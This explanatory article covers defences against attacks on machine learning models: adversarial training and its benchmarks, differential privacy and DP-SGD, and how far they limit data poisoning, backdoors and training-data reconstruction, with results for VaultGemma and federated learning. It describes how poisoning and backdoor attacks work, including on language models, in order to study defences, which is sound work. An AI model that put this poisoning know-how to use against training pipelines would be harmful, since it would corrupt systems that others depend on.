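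Later researchers found that the failure, which they call catastrophic overfitting, can begin suddenly, partway through training. Accuracy against single-step attacks stays high while accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses. Mehouachi and Jabari reproduced it on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, and the collapse coincided with a rise in the size of the input gradient. Even a modest multi-step attack would expose this failure, which an evaluation using only FGSM would miss.

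Mehouachi and Jabari propose that the problem arises when most of the gradient is concentrated in a few input values. FGSM ignores the sizes of the entries and moves every value equally far. For a gradient g with d entries, the angle φ between g and the FGSM step satisfies

cos φ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂ √d)

where ‖g‖₂ is the ordinary length of the gradient. If all the entries have the same size, the angle is zero. If nearly all of the gradient lies in one of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the angle is about 89 degrees, so the step is almost perpendicular to the steepest direction. Their remedy changes the shape of the permitted region during training, so that concentrated gradients produce less extreme steps. They present the mechanism as a hypothesis, and the link between concentration and collapse is partly a correlation.

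An older and simpler remedy adds random noise before the single step. On RobustBench, a small network trained this way has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, close to the 44.04% of the larger PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The remedies become less reliable as r grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared PGD training with N-FGSM, a single-step method that uses stronger noise, on CIFAR-100. At r = 8/255, robust accuracy was 23.78% with PGD training and 22.68% with N-FGSM. At r = 32/255, it fell to 4.13% with PGD training and 0.00% with N-FGSM.

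The strength of the training attack also matters for text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models, until an attack called GCG succeeded at most 10% of the time. GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens (words or word fragments) to replace. Training against a weaker attack that inserted random tokens did not reach this target at any model size.

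### TRADES

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the best-known variant of adversarial training. In its usual form, the loss for one example is

L(x, y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's set of probabilities for x, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the maximum is over every x′ within r of x. The first term rewards a correct prediction on the original image. The second penalises predictions that change nearby, and it does not use the label at all. In the linear example at r = 0.6, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.88 to 0.40, and the second term would penalise that drop.

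The trainer chooses β. A larger value puts more weight on stable predictions and less on accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Standard PGD training has no such setting, because it trains only on the perturbed images. TRADES still needs an attack to find x′, and some of its settings produce the masking described earlier.

RobustBench lists a TRADES model and a PGD-trained model from Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture. The TRADES model has higher robust accuracy (53.08% against 44.04%) but lower clean accuracy (84.92% against 87.14%). Its perturbation radius was 0.031, just below 8/255. The two training runs may also have differed in other ways, so the TRADES loss may not explain the whole nine-point gain in robust accuracy.

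### Progress on CIFAR-10

When Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in 2017, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. It was 64.2% on adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy and 86.0% on those from a copy with ordinary training. The iterative attacks reduced accuracy more than the single-step one, and the white-box attacks reduced it more than the transferred ones, as expected if the gradients are informative.

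The later test with AutoAttack gave 44.04% for the version on RobustBench, a change of less than two points. Many of the masked defences, by contrast, had lost nearly all their claimed robustness within a few years. The small change supports the conjecture about PGD, at least for this network.

AutoAttack combines two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and the black-box Square attack. *RobustBench*, a benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally requires defences to have non-zero input gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time. These rules exclude many but not all masked defences, so the ranking also shows the lowest accuracy from any known attack, including adaptive ones. The table uses that figure, at r = 8/255 unless stated above. The number pairs in WideResNet names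 give the network's depth and width.

| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | – | 94.78% | 0.0% | None |
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | None |
| Larger network, WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% | None |
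| The same network with more data | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Yes, number not listed |
| WideResNet-70-16 with synthetic data | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic |
| Current leader, WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

The two models from 2020 give the most informative comparison because they come from the same paper and have the same architecture. Additional images raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by almost six. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so later researchers used image generators to make more.

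*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the current leading model. Training it to sort tiny images into ten classes took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb the paper uses for language models, training Llama 7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10^22. AutoAttack still makes the leading model misclassify about one image in four.

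*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked this model first in June 2026. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the lack of progress since then may partly reflect a lack of submissions. Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust because it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an operation to the top-ranked model's network after training. An adaptive attack using BPDA, the substitution method described earlier, lowers its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. Another model, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% once testers added examples transferred from a related network.

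Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. The leading CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a RobustBench robust accuracy of 42.66% at the same radius. On ImageNet, researchers usually test at r = 4/255, half the CIFAR radius, and Bunzel reports a best robust accuracy of 62.12% there. That model also uses MeanSparse, so an adaptive attack might lower this figure too.

### Can more computation close the gap?

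Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets that varied in size and quality. They then fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. E remains however large they become, and both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

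The formulas indicated that the record model of 2023 was too large for its training budget, so the researchers trained a smaller network on more images with the same total computation. This network had 79 million parameters and reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record model, which had 267 million.

The researchers' long-range forecast was that, with perfect synthetic data, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This forecast extrapolates across many orders of magnitude and assumes similar networks and training methods, so it is better evidence against simply scaling up current methods than against progress in general.

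Some of the remaining errors may be due to the attacked images rather than the network. The team asked three of its own members and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 test images that its best model had misclassified under AutoAttack. It judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced something that looked like another class. Excluding those images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Average human accuracy would be 90.46% on the full set, assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right. This is a rough estimate, since the three participants all came from the research team, but it does suggest that 8/255 is large enough on such small images to make the "correct" label wrong some of the time.

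*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also measured how the computation needed for adversarial training grows with the size of a text classifier. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the 10% target, but each round of training took more computation. The fitted exponent for total computation was between 0.55 and 0.66 when the researchers left out one model size at a time. If that trend continued, a model ten times larger would need roughly four times as much computation to defend. The result is for one target and one main attack, and does not show that larger models would resist a stronger attack.

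### What the robustness covers and what it costs

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies to changes of at most 8/255 per value. Robust accuracy tends to fall quickly as the allowed change grows, even when the model is trained on changes of that size. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% that a classifier would score by giving every image the same label.

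The type of perturbation can matter as much as its size. An attacker might alter a few pixels heavily, or limit the perturbation's total length instead of the change to each value. Mehouachi and Jabari found that training against perturbations limited in total length avoided catastrophic overfitting but gave only limited protection against perturbations limited at each value. *Auto-ART* recommends testing with several measures of distance because using only one can miss a model's worst failures.

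Adversarially trained models can also do worse on some natural changes to an image. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a model with ordinary training classified 74.4% of very foggy CIFAR-10 images correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, however, adversarial training helped. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, that fine-tuning networks on adversarial examples improved robustness to changes in structure but not in colour.

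The loss of clean accuracy is easy to underestimate because papers usually compare a new robust model with older robust models, not with an undefended one. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The RobustBench models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons across the whole study used a related architecture because no published figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average gap was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

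The current CIFAR-10 leader scores only 1.1 points below the undefended network in the table, but it is a larger network and was trained on 300 million more images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument that it is, and another paper's argument that a better definition of robustness could remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy. The gap has narrowed over the years, but no model in Bunzel's study matched the best ordinary classifier on its dataset.

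Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because the trainer has to attack every batch before the model learns from it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration require nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. This estimate excludes the extra computation for the larger networks and datasets that the best results require. The trained model classifies an input in a single ordinary pass, so it needs more computation than an ordinarily trained model only if it is larger.

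## How differential privacy works and what it bounds

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies only to the attacks that testers have tried. Differential privacy gives a limit that holds for every attack, including future ones, although the limit may be too loose to be useful. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 for statistics computed from databases. A training algorithm must make random choices to satisfy differential privacy, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. The guarantee limits how much one record can change the probabilities of those models.

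Let M be the training algorithm, let D and D′ be any two training sets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of results, such as all the models that would let a particular spam message through. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, in every case,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, explain why the randomness is necessary. Suppose an attacker knows every training record except one and has two candidates for it. If training is deterministic, the attacker can train a model on each candidate and see which one matches the released model. Under differential privacy, and ignoring δ, seeing the released model can change the attacker's odds between the two candidates by a factor of at most e^ε. If the candidates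 were equally likely beforehand, the attacker guesses correctly at most 73% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no protection against this attacker.

The δ term allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so δ must be small compared with 1/n, where n is the number of records. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives ε ≈ 1 and δ ≤ 1/n as the requirement for hiding whether a record was in the data.

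### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes ordinary gradient descent in the following way:

1. The trainer puts each record into the batch independently with probability q.
2. The trainer computes a separate parameter gradient g for every record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. If the length ‖g‖ of a gradient is more than C, the trainer multiplies the gradient by C/‖g‖. The direction stays the same and the length becomes C.
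4. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients, then adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. The trainer divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

In the spam filter, the message (1, 1.5) with the false label "legitimate" has the parameter gradient (0.62, 0.93, 0.62), whose last entry is for b and whose length is 1.28. Clipping with C = 0.5 shrinks the gradient to (0.24, 0.36, 0.24), so the poisoned record moves the weights less than half as far as it would without clipping.

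Clipping alone does not hide the record, because dividing the first two entries by the third still gives (1, 1.5). With σ = 1, the noise added to each entry has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the random draws are (0.31, −0.52, 0.08), the noisy gradient is (0.55, −0.16, 0.32), and the same division gives about (1.7, −0.5).

The noise is proportional to the clipping threshold C because adding or removing one record changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C. Without clipping, a single unusual record could have a gradient so large that no fixed amount of noise would hide it.

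Each step reveals a little more about the data, so the trainer has to account for the total over all T steps. Hayes and colleagues give the approximation

ε ≈ q√(T · ln(1/δ)) / σ

Taking four times as many steps doubles ε, and doubling the noise halves it. A smaller q also lowers ε, since an attacker can't tell which batches contained the record. In practice, trainers use software that calculates a tighter bound on ε numerically.

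This accounting assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update. The guarantee also covers the final model, because further calculation on the noisy updates cannot weaken it unless that calculation uses the private data again. It does not protect against anyone who sees the gradients before the noise is added. In federated learning, a server that adds the noise itself can still inspect the exact updates it receives from clients.

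### What counts as one record

A published ε is hard to interpret without knowing what the trainer counted as one record. In image classification, a record is usually one labelled image, so someone who appears in many photographs gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

For text, the unit of privacy may be a sequence of fixed length. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy, using a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit. When Google prepared the data, it could split a long document across several sequences or pack several short documents into one. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records.

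A federated system can make the user the unit of privacy by clipping each client's whole update and adding noise to it. This gives someone who contributed many records much stronger protection than an example-level guarantee with the same ε, but it usually requires more noise relative to the useful part of the update.

### A limit on poisoning

Differential privacy's guarantee for a single record also implies a guarantee for a group of records. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to bound what a poisoning attacker can achieve.

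Suppose an attacker changes k records. Making the changes one at a time gives a chain of training sets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ, where D₀ is clean and each set differs from the one before it in a single record. Let pᵢ be the probability that training on Dᵢ produces some bad outcome, such as a model that classifies a particular abnormal scan as normal. The definition gives pᵢ ≤ e^ε pᵢ₋₁ + δ. Applying this k times, and writing p for p₀, gives

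pₖ ≤ e^(kε) p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The last term is the sum of the δ's from every link in the chain, each multiplied by e^ε for every later link.

If an outcome has probability p = 1% before poisoning and δ is ignored, then with ε = 0.1 and k = 10 changed records, the factor e^(kε) is e and the probability after poisoning is at most 2.7%. With ε = 1 and k = 5, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. For this outcome, the limit is below 100% only when k is less than 4.6/ε, which allows up to 46 changed records at ε = 0.1, four at ε = 1 and none at ε = 8.

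With δ = 10⁻⁵, the δ term adds only 0.016 percentage points in the example with ten records. The term can matter far more when the outcome would otherwise be very rare, as a model's response to a backdoor trigger might be. If p is one in a million, ε = 1 and k = 10, the first term is 2.2% and the δ term is 12.8%.

Ma and colleagues bound how much an attacker can reduce the expected cost, which measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records, rounded up, to reduce the expected cost by a factor of τ. At ε = 0.1, halving it requires changing at least seven records. The attacker can never reduce it to zero when δ = 0, but may be able to when δ is above zero by changing enough records.

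Because S can be any set of models, the same formula covers availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. But the starting probability p comes from private training on clean data, so it may be high even without an attack if the noise makes the model inaccurate. Some papers define neighbouring training sets as differing by one replaced record, and others by one added or removed record. If ε refers to adding or removing, altering a record counts as two changes, so k doubles.

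Researchers are still developing guarantees of this kind. Recent papers include *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which covers poisoning and differential privacy in one framework, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

### A limit on reconstruction

An attacker can sometimes guess a private record without seeing the model, so Balle and colleagues compare reconstruction with guessing. They count a reconstruction as successful if its error, by a chosen measure, is below a chosen threshold. They define κ as the highest probability of success for an attacker who knows how likely each possible record is but ignores the model.

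Now suppose that the attacker sees the model and also knows every other training record. The argument compares two situations:

- In the real one, the trainer used the target record. Let γ be the attacker's probability of success.
- In the imaginary one, the trainer used a dummy record in place of the target. The model then contains no information about the target, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most κ.

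The two training sets differ in one record. With δ = 0, each possible success is at most e^ε times as likely in the real situation as in the imaginary one. Averaging over all the possible targets gives

γ ≤ e^ε κ

If κ is 0.1%, the limit is 0.27% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, so it guarantees no protection. The limit depends heavily on how much the attacker already knows. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where the attacker wants only the four digits on the licence plate. With 10,000 equally likely combinations, κ is 0.01%, and the limit at ε = 8 is about 30%.

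At the other extreme, an attacker might know only that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each. The chance of guessing the image exactly is then so small that e^ε κ stays below 1 until ε passes 17,000. Real attackers know more than this about photographs, but the calculation shows why an ε far too large to hide whether a record was present can still prevent its reconstruction.

### Tighter limits for DP-SGD

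The formula γ ≤ e^ε κ requires δ = 0, and DP-SGD does not satisfy that condition because it uses Gaussian noise. Balle and colleagues derived another version for such algorithms from Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of the probability ratios instead of the largest ratio. For training that uses every record at every step (q = 1), it gives

γ ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √(T/2σ²))²)

as long as the first square root is larger than the second.

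Hayes and colleagues obtained a tighter limit by working directly with the distribution of the noisy updates. They consider every event that has probability at most κ when the target is absent, and calculate the highest probability that any of them can have when the target is present. With q = 1, this reduces to a comparison of two bell curves:

γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For example, √T/σ = 1.67 corresponds to ε ≈ 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For κ = 0.1%, the Rényi version limits reconstruction to about 12% and the direct calculation limits it to about 8%, while multiplying by e^ε gives no limit.

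To test how tight their limit was, Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker ten images, one of which was the target. The attacker knew all the other training data and subtracted its contribution from each noisy update, then chose the image whose clipped gradient best aligned with what remained. The attack's success rate was close to the theoretical limit on a CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 1, 10 and 100, so no other attack could have done much better under those conditions.

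ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. One experiment kept ε at 4 and T at 100, and adjusted the noise for each value of q. The upper bound on the probability of identifying the target among ten candidates was about 20% at q = 0.01 and 35% at q = 0.99. Actual attacks succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time. Two models with the same published ε can therefore protect their data to different degrees.

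In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) derive bounds of the same form for all three risks. They argue that earlier methods of translating privacy parameters into concrete risks were too pessimistic and inconsistent with one another.

A limit on an attacker's probability of success suits a secret such as a licence plate, but even a blurred reconstruction of a face may do harm. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) instead calculate the smallest average error any attacker could achieve. They first use the sampling rates and noise multipliers to bound how many bits of information the updates reveal about one record. They then estimate how varied the records are. Finally, they calculate the minimum error from these two quantities using rate-distortion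 theory, which relates the length of a description to the accuracy it allows.

The error scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attacker does no better than guessing the average record. At ε = 8, the minimum pixel error was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image datasets. At ε = 16 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it was 0.513, and a measure closer to human perception gave 0.588. These are averages over the population, so an attacker might reconstruct particular records much more accurately.

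### Budgets and accuracy in current models

Bourne and Allison use a common grouping in which ε ≤ 1 is strong, values up to 10 are reasonable and anything higher is weak. They note that the "reasonable" and "weak" tiers rest on common practice and attack experiments, not on what the guarantee implies.

The table shows how much accuracy some private models lose. For the CIFAR-10 rows, Hayes and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet without differential privacy and trained only its last layer privately, so the guarantee covers the CIFAR-10 images but not the ImageNet ones. VaultGemma, whose guarantee covers its whole training set, is compared with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy.

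| Model and test | ε | Accuracy with privacy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last layer only | 1 | 61.88% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-10, last layer only | 10 | 89.09% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-10, last layer only | 100 | 91.27% | 93.91% |
| CelebA | 16 | 96.1% | about 97% |
| VaultGemma, easy science questions (ARC-E) | 2 | 51.78% | 71.34% |
| VaultGemma, completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 2 | 39.09% | 61.04% |
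| VaultGemma, social situations (SIQA) | 2 | 46.16% | 49.28% |
| VaultGemma, factual trivia (TriviaQA) | 2 | 11.24% | 39.75% |

The gaps between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B may not come from privacy alone. Google trained VaultGemma on the data for the older Gemma 2 series and mostly followed that series' training recipe, so Gemma 3 1B had other advantages. The technical report compares VaultGemma's usefulness with that of non-private models from about five years earlier. GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 47.91% on HellaSwag and 6.00% on TriviaQA.

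VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 1B. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual scores of 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B on AI topics, and 39.5% and 50.4% on science topics.

Private training also takes more computation. The amount of noise in each step does not depend on the batch size, so a larger batch reduces its relative effect. VaultGemma's batches averaged 517,989 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips with a noise multiplier of 0.614. The privacy guarantee was ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement also reports that the noise makes training less stable.

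As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page still listed the model at one billion parameters with the same privacy budget. Sinha, one of VaultGemma's developers, has since presented tools for privately fine-tuning language models on a company's own data in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026). Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private training from the start, but it leaves the original training data unprotected, as noted in the VaultGemma report.

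The report tested for memorisation by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or close matches, while every non-private Gemma model produced some. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) used a harder test, with sequences that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%.

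This result is consistent with the guarantee, because with five copies of a sequence and ε = 2, the factor e^(kε) is about 22,000. But Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how many copies it contained. Gemma 2 2B is also the larger model, which may explain some of the difference.

The formal limit gives very weak protection against poisoning at this budget. For an outcome with p = 1%, two poisoned sequences raise the limit to 55%, and three raise it above 100%. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so a realistic attacker could easily poison more than three.

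### Why a weak limit can accompany real protection

When the formula gives a limit above 100%, it does not rule out any level of attack success. An attack may still fail, and for several reasons the limit may be far above what an attacker can achieve.

The simplest poisoning limit multiplies p by the largest ratio that the definition allows, once for each record. With Gaussian noise, ratios that large occur only in very unlikely outcomes, so this limit is looser than necessary. The reasoning that Hayes and colleagues used for reconstruction gives a tighter one. If training uses every record at every step, k added records can shift the sum of the gradients by at most kC, so √T/σ becomes k√T/σ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, √T/σ is about 0.27. Five added records can then raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most about 16%, compared with 148% under the simple formula. Ten can raise it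 to about 64%.

Even this tighter limit assumes that every poisoned record produces a gradient of length C in the most harmful direction at every step. A real record's gradient depends on the model and changes as the model learns. Clipping also restricts poisoning regardless of how much noise the trainer adds. If two records in a batch of 500 are poisoned, together they can add at most 2C to the sum of the gradients. This cap would still apply with very little noise, when ε would be enormous and the formal limit useless.

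The limits on reconstruction assume an attacker who has seen every update and knows every other training record. Someone who downloads a finished model has far less information. Hayes and colleagues note that, in some settings simple enough to analyse mathematically, releasing only the final model gives a stronger guarantee than releasing every update.

A gap between a limit and the best known attack may only mean that the attack is weak. Ma and colleagues found that their poisoning attacks on private models fell short of the limit given by their formula. They suggested that either the formula does not account for how the particular model learns or their attacks were not effective enough.

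Research on reconstruction shows that such a gap can close quickly when the attacker has more information. The attack from Balle and colleagues used only the final model and failed at any reasonable privacy setting. When Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker all the noisy updates, the error at large values of ε fell by orders of magnitude. That attack still needed an ε of more than 100 to work well on handwritten digits, and more than 1,000 on CIFAR-10. The success rate came close to the theoretical limit only when they also gave the attacker a shortlist of candidates.

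## How the three defences perform against data poisoning

At ε = 2, the formal limit on poisoning no longer rules out any outcome after a few poisoned records. DP-SGD might still block larger attacks in practice, because it clips every gradient and adds noise even when the guarantee is weak. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) tested this by using DP-SGD as a defence against poisoning, regardless of how much privacy it provided.

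One experiment tested whether poisoned records behave differently during training by comparing the parameter gradients of poisoned and clean images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs. Some poisons were dresses with a coat overlaid, still labelled "dress". Others had a white square in the corner and the label "coat". Both kinds produced longer gradients than clean images early in training, and the overlaid images also pulled the weights in a conflicting direction. The difference faded for the white squares as the model learned to respond to them. If poisoned gradients are longer, clipping should weaken them more than it weakens clean ones.

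### One poison at a time

The targeted attack in these experiments needs only one altered record. The attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, chooses a test input (the target) for the model to misclassify. The attacker then slightly alters a record from another class so that the model's internal representation of it resembles that of the target. The altered record keeps its correct label. After the defender retrains the model on this record, the model may assign the target to the record's class.

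For each target, Hong and colleagues prepared up to 100 candidate poisons and tried them separately. They counted the target as a success if any candidate caused the error at any point during retraining without much loss of overall accuracy. A success rate of 46.58% means the attacker found a working poison for 46.58% of the targets, and an individual poison would work less often.

The table gives results for three kinds of model. Purchase-100 contains shopping records in 100 classes. C is the clipping threshold and σ is the noise multiplier. The last column is the fraction of original accuracy that the model lost.

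| Data and model | C | σ | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | No clipping | 0 | 46.58% | – |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 0.1 | 0 | 9.33% | under 10% |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 4.0 | 0.01 | 8.97% | under 10% |
| FashionMNIST, small neural network | 1.0 | 0 | 1.33% | 4% |
| FashionMNIST, small neural network | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0% | under 10% |
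| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | No clipping | 0 | 50.00% | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.1 | 0 | 21.00% | 48% |

The two best-known results, the falls from 46.58% to 9.33% and from 50% to 21%, come from clipping without noise. Without noise, ε is infinite, so these models had no differential privacy. The CIFAR-10 model also lost almost half its accuracy.

Adding noise gave mixed results. On Purchase-100, looser clipping with a little noise worked about as well as tight clipping alone. On CIFAR-10, a setting with σ = 0.4 had a success rate of 21.21% and lost only 15% of the model's accuracy. Noise alone should not improve accuracy, so this setting probably also used looser clipping. Only the FashionMNIST setting with σ = 0.8 in the table used noise on the scale of private training. For comparison, VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614.

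Some of the protection remained when the defender used DP-SGD for only part of the training. With C = 4 and σ = 0.01, the attack succeeded on 17.81% of targets when the defender used DP-SGD only for retraining on the poisoned data, and on 16.67% when the defender used it only for the original training on clean data. A company that releases a model for others to adapt might therefore give them some protection by training it with DP-SGD, although this experiment used only logistic regression.

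### Several poisons at once

Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could add several poisons for the same target. On Purchase-100, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping threshold. As the threshold C fell from 8.0 to 0.1, the average number of poisons needed for a success rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Clipping limits each poison's gradient to length C, but five poisons whose gradients point in the same direction can still contribute a total of 5C.

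Noise reduced the attack's success rate, but the models lost most of their accuracy. With σ = 0.4, the attack on logistic regression succeeded 7.14% of the time and needed an average of 27.5 poisons, while the model lost 74.8% of its accuracy. A neural network with σ = 1.0 resisted every attack but lost 61.2% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues note that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, even though gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient instead, but that would lose the privacy guarantee.

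Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, cite Hong and colleagues as showing that noise is the main source of DP-SGD's robustness to poisoning. That fits the results with several poisons but not with one, where clipping alone achieved most of the reduction.

Hong and colleagues also tested two availability attacks on a logistic regression model that separated dresses from coats. The attacker added up to 40 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. Without a defence, random label changes reduced the model's accuracy by only 2.8%. Clipping at C = 4 limited the drop to 1.1%, and adding noise to that setting made the drop larger.

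DP-SGD did not stop the other attack, which Steinhardt and colleagues designed. The undefended model lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and a model clipped at C = 2 lost slightly more, 21.7%. Looser clipping and added noise didn't help either. At the highest dose the attacker used 4,320 poisons, of which 3,970 were copies of a single coat image and the other 350 were dress images of two types. The model first learned to separate these few repeated points and only then adjusted to the clean images. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and a defender who removed duplicates would presumably catch most of the poisons. But the attack shows that many similar gradients can add up even when clipping limits each of them.

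### Poisoned clients in federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a few clients can poison their local data, which ordinary training then turns into harmful updates. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a targeted attack of this kind, in which the malicious clients relabel one CIFAR-10 class as another without adding a trigger.

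With 10% of clients malicious, weak noise (C = 0.1 and σ = 0.1) left the poisoned updates clearly separate from the honest ones. Stronger noise (C = 0.5 and σ = 2) could cancel the poison's effect when few clients were malicious. If most clients are malicious, they can dominate the average update in some rounds, and noise cannot restore the honest direction. Noise also lowered accuracy on the classes the attacker had not targeted.

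The timing of the attack also mattered. In a run of 200 rounds, poisoning during the first 120 faded as honest clients continued to train, while poisoning during the last 60 did more lasting damage. Honest updates become small late in training, but poisoned ones stay large. Wei and colleagues therefore propose noise that starts strong and shrinks along with the updates. This protected well when 5% or 10% of clients were malicious. However, they warn that the weaker noise may no longer cancel the poison in later rounds, when attacks do the most harm.

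Noise may also help the attacker. Many servers look for malicious clients by clustering the updates and removing outliers. Noise strong enough to blur the clusters would make a poisoned update harder to spot. A server also can't rely on clients to add the noise or clip their own updates, since a compromised client might do neither.

### Correct labels and small changes

The theoretical case for adversarial training is stronger against one kind of availability poisoning, in which the attacker changes each training image slightly but leaves its label correct. Checking the labels therefore does not reveal the attack. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves that adversarial training limits the damage.

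Suppose that x is a clean image with label y, and that the attacker replaces it with x′, which is at most r away. Distance works in both directions, so x is also at most r away from x′. When the trainer searches for the worst input within r of x′, the original image is one of the candidates. The worst loss in that region must therefore be at least as high as the loss on x:

L(x, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(x′ + δ, y)

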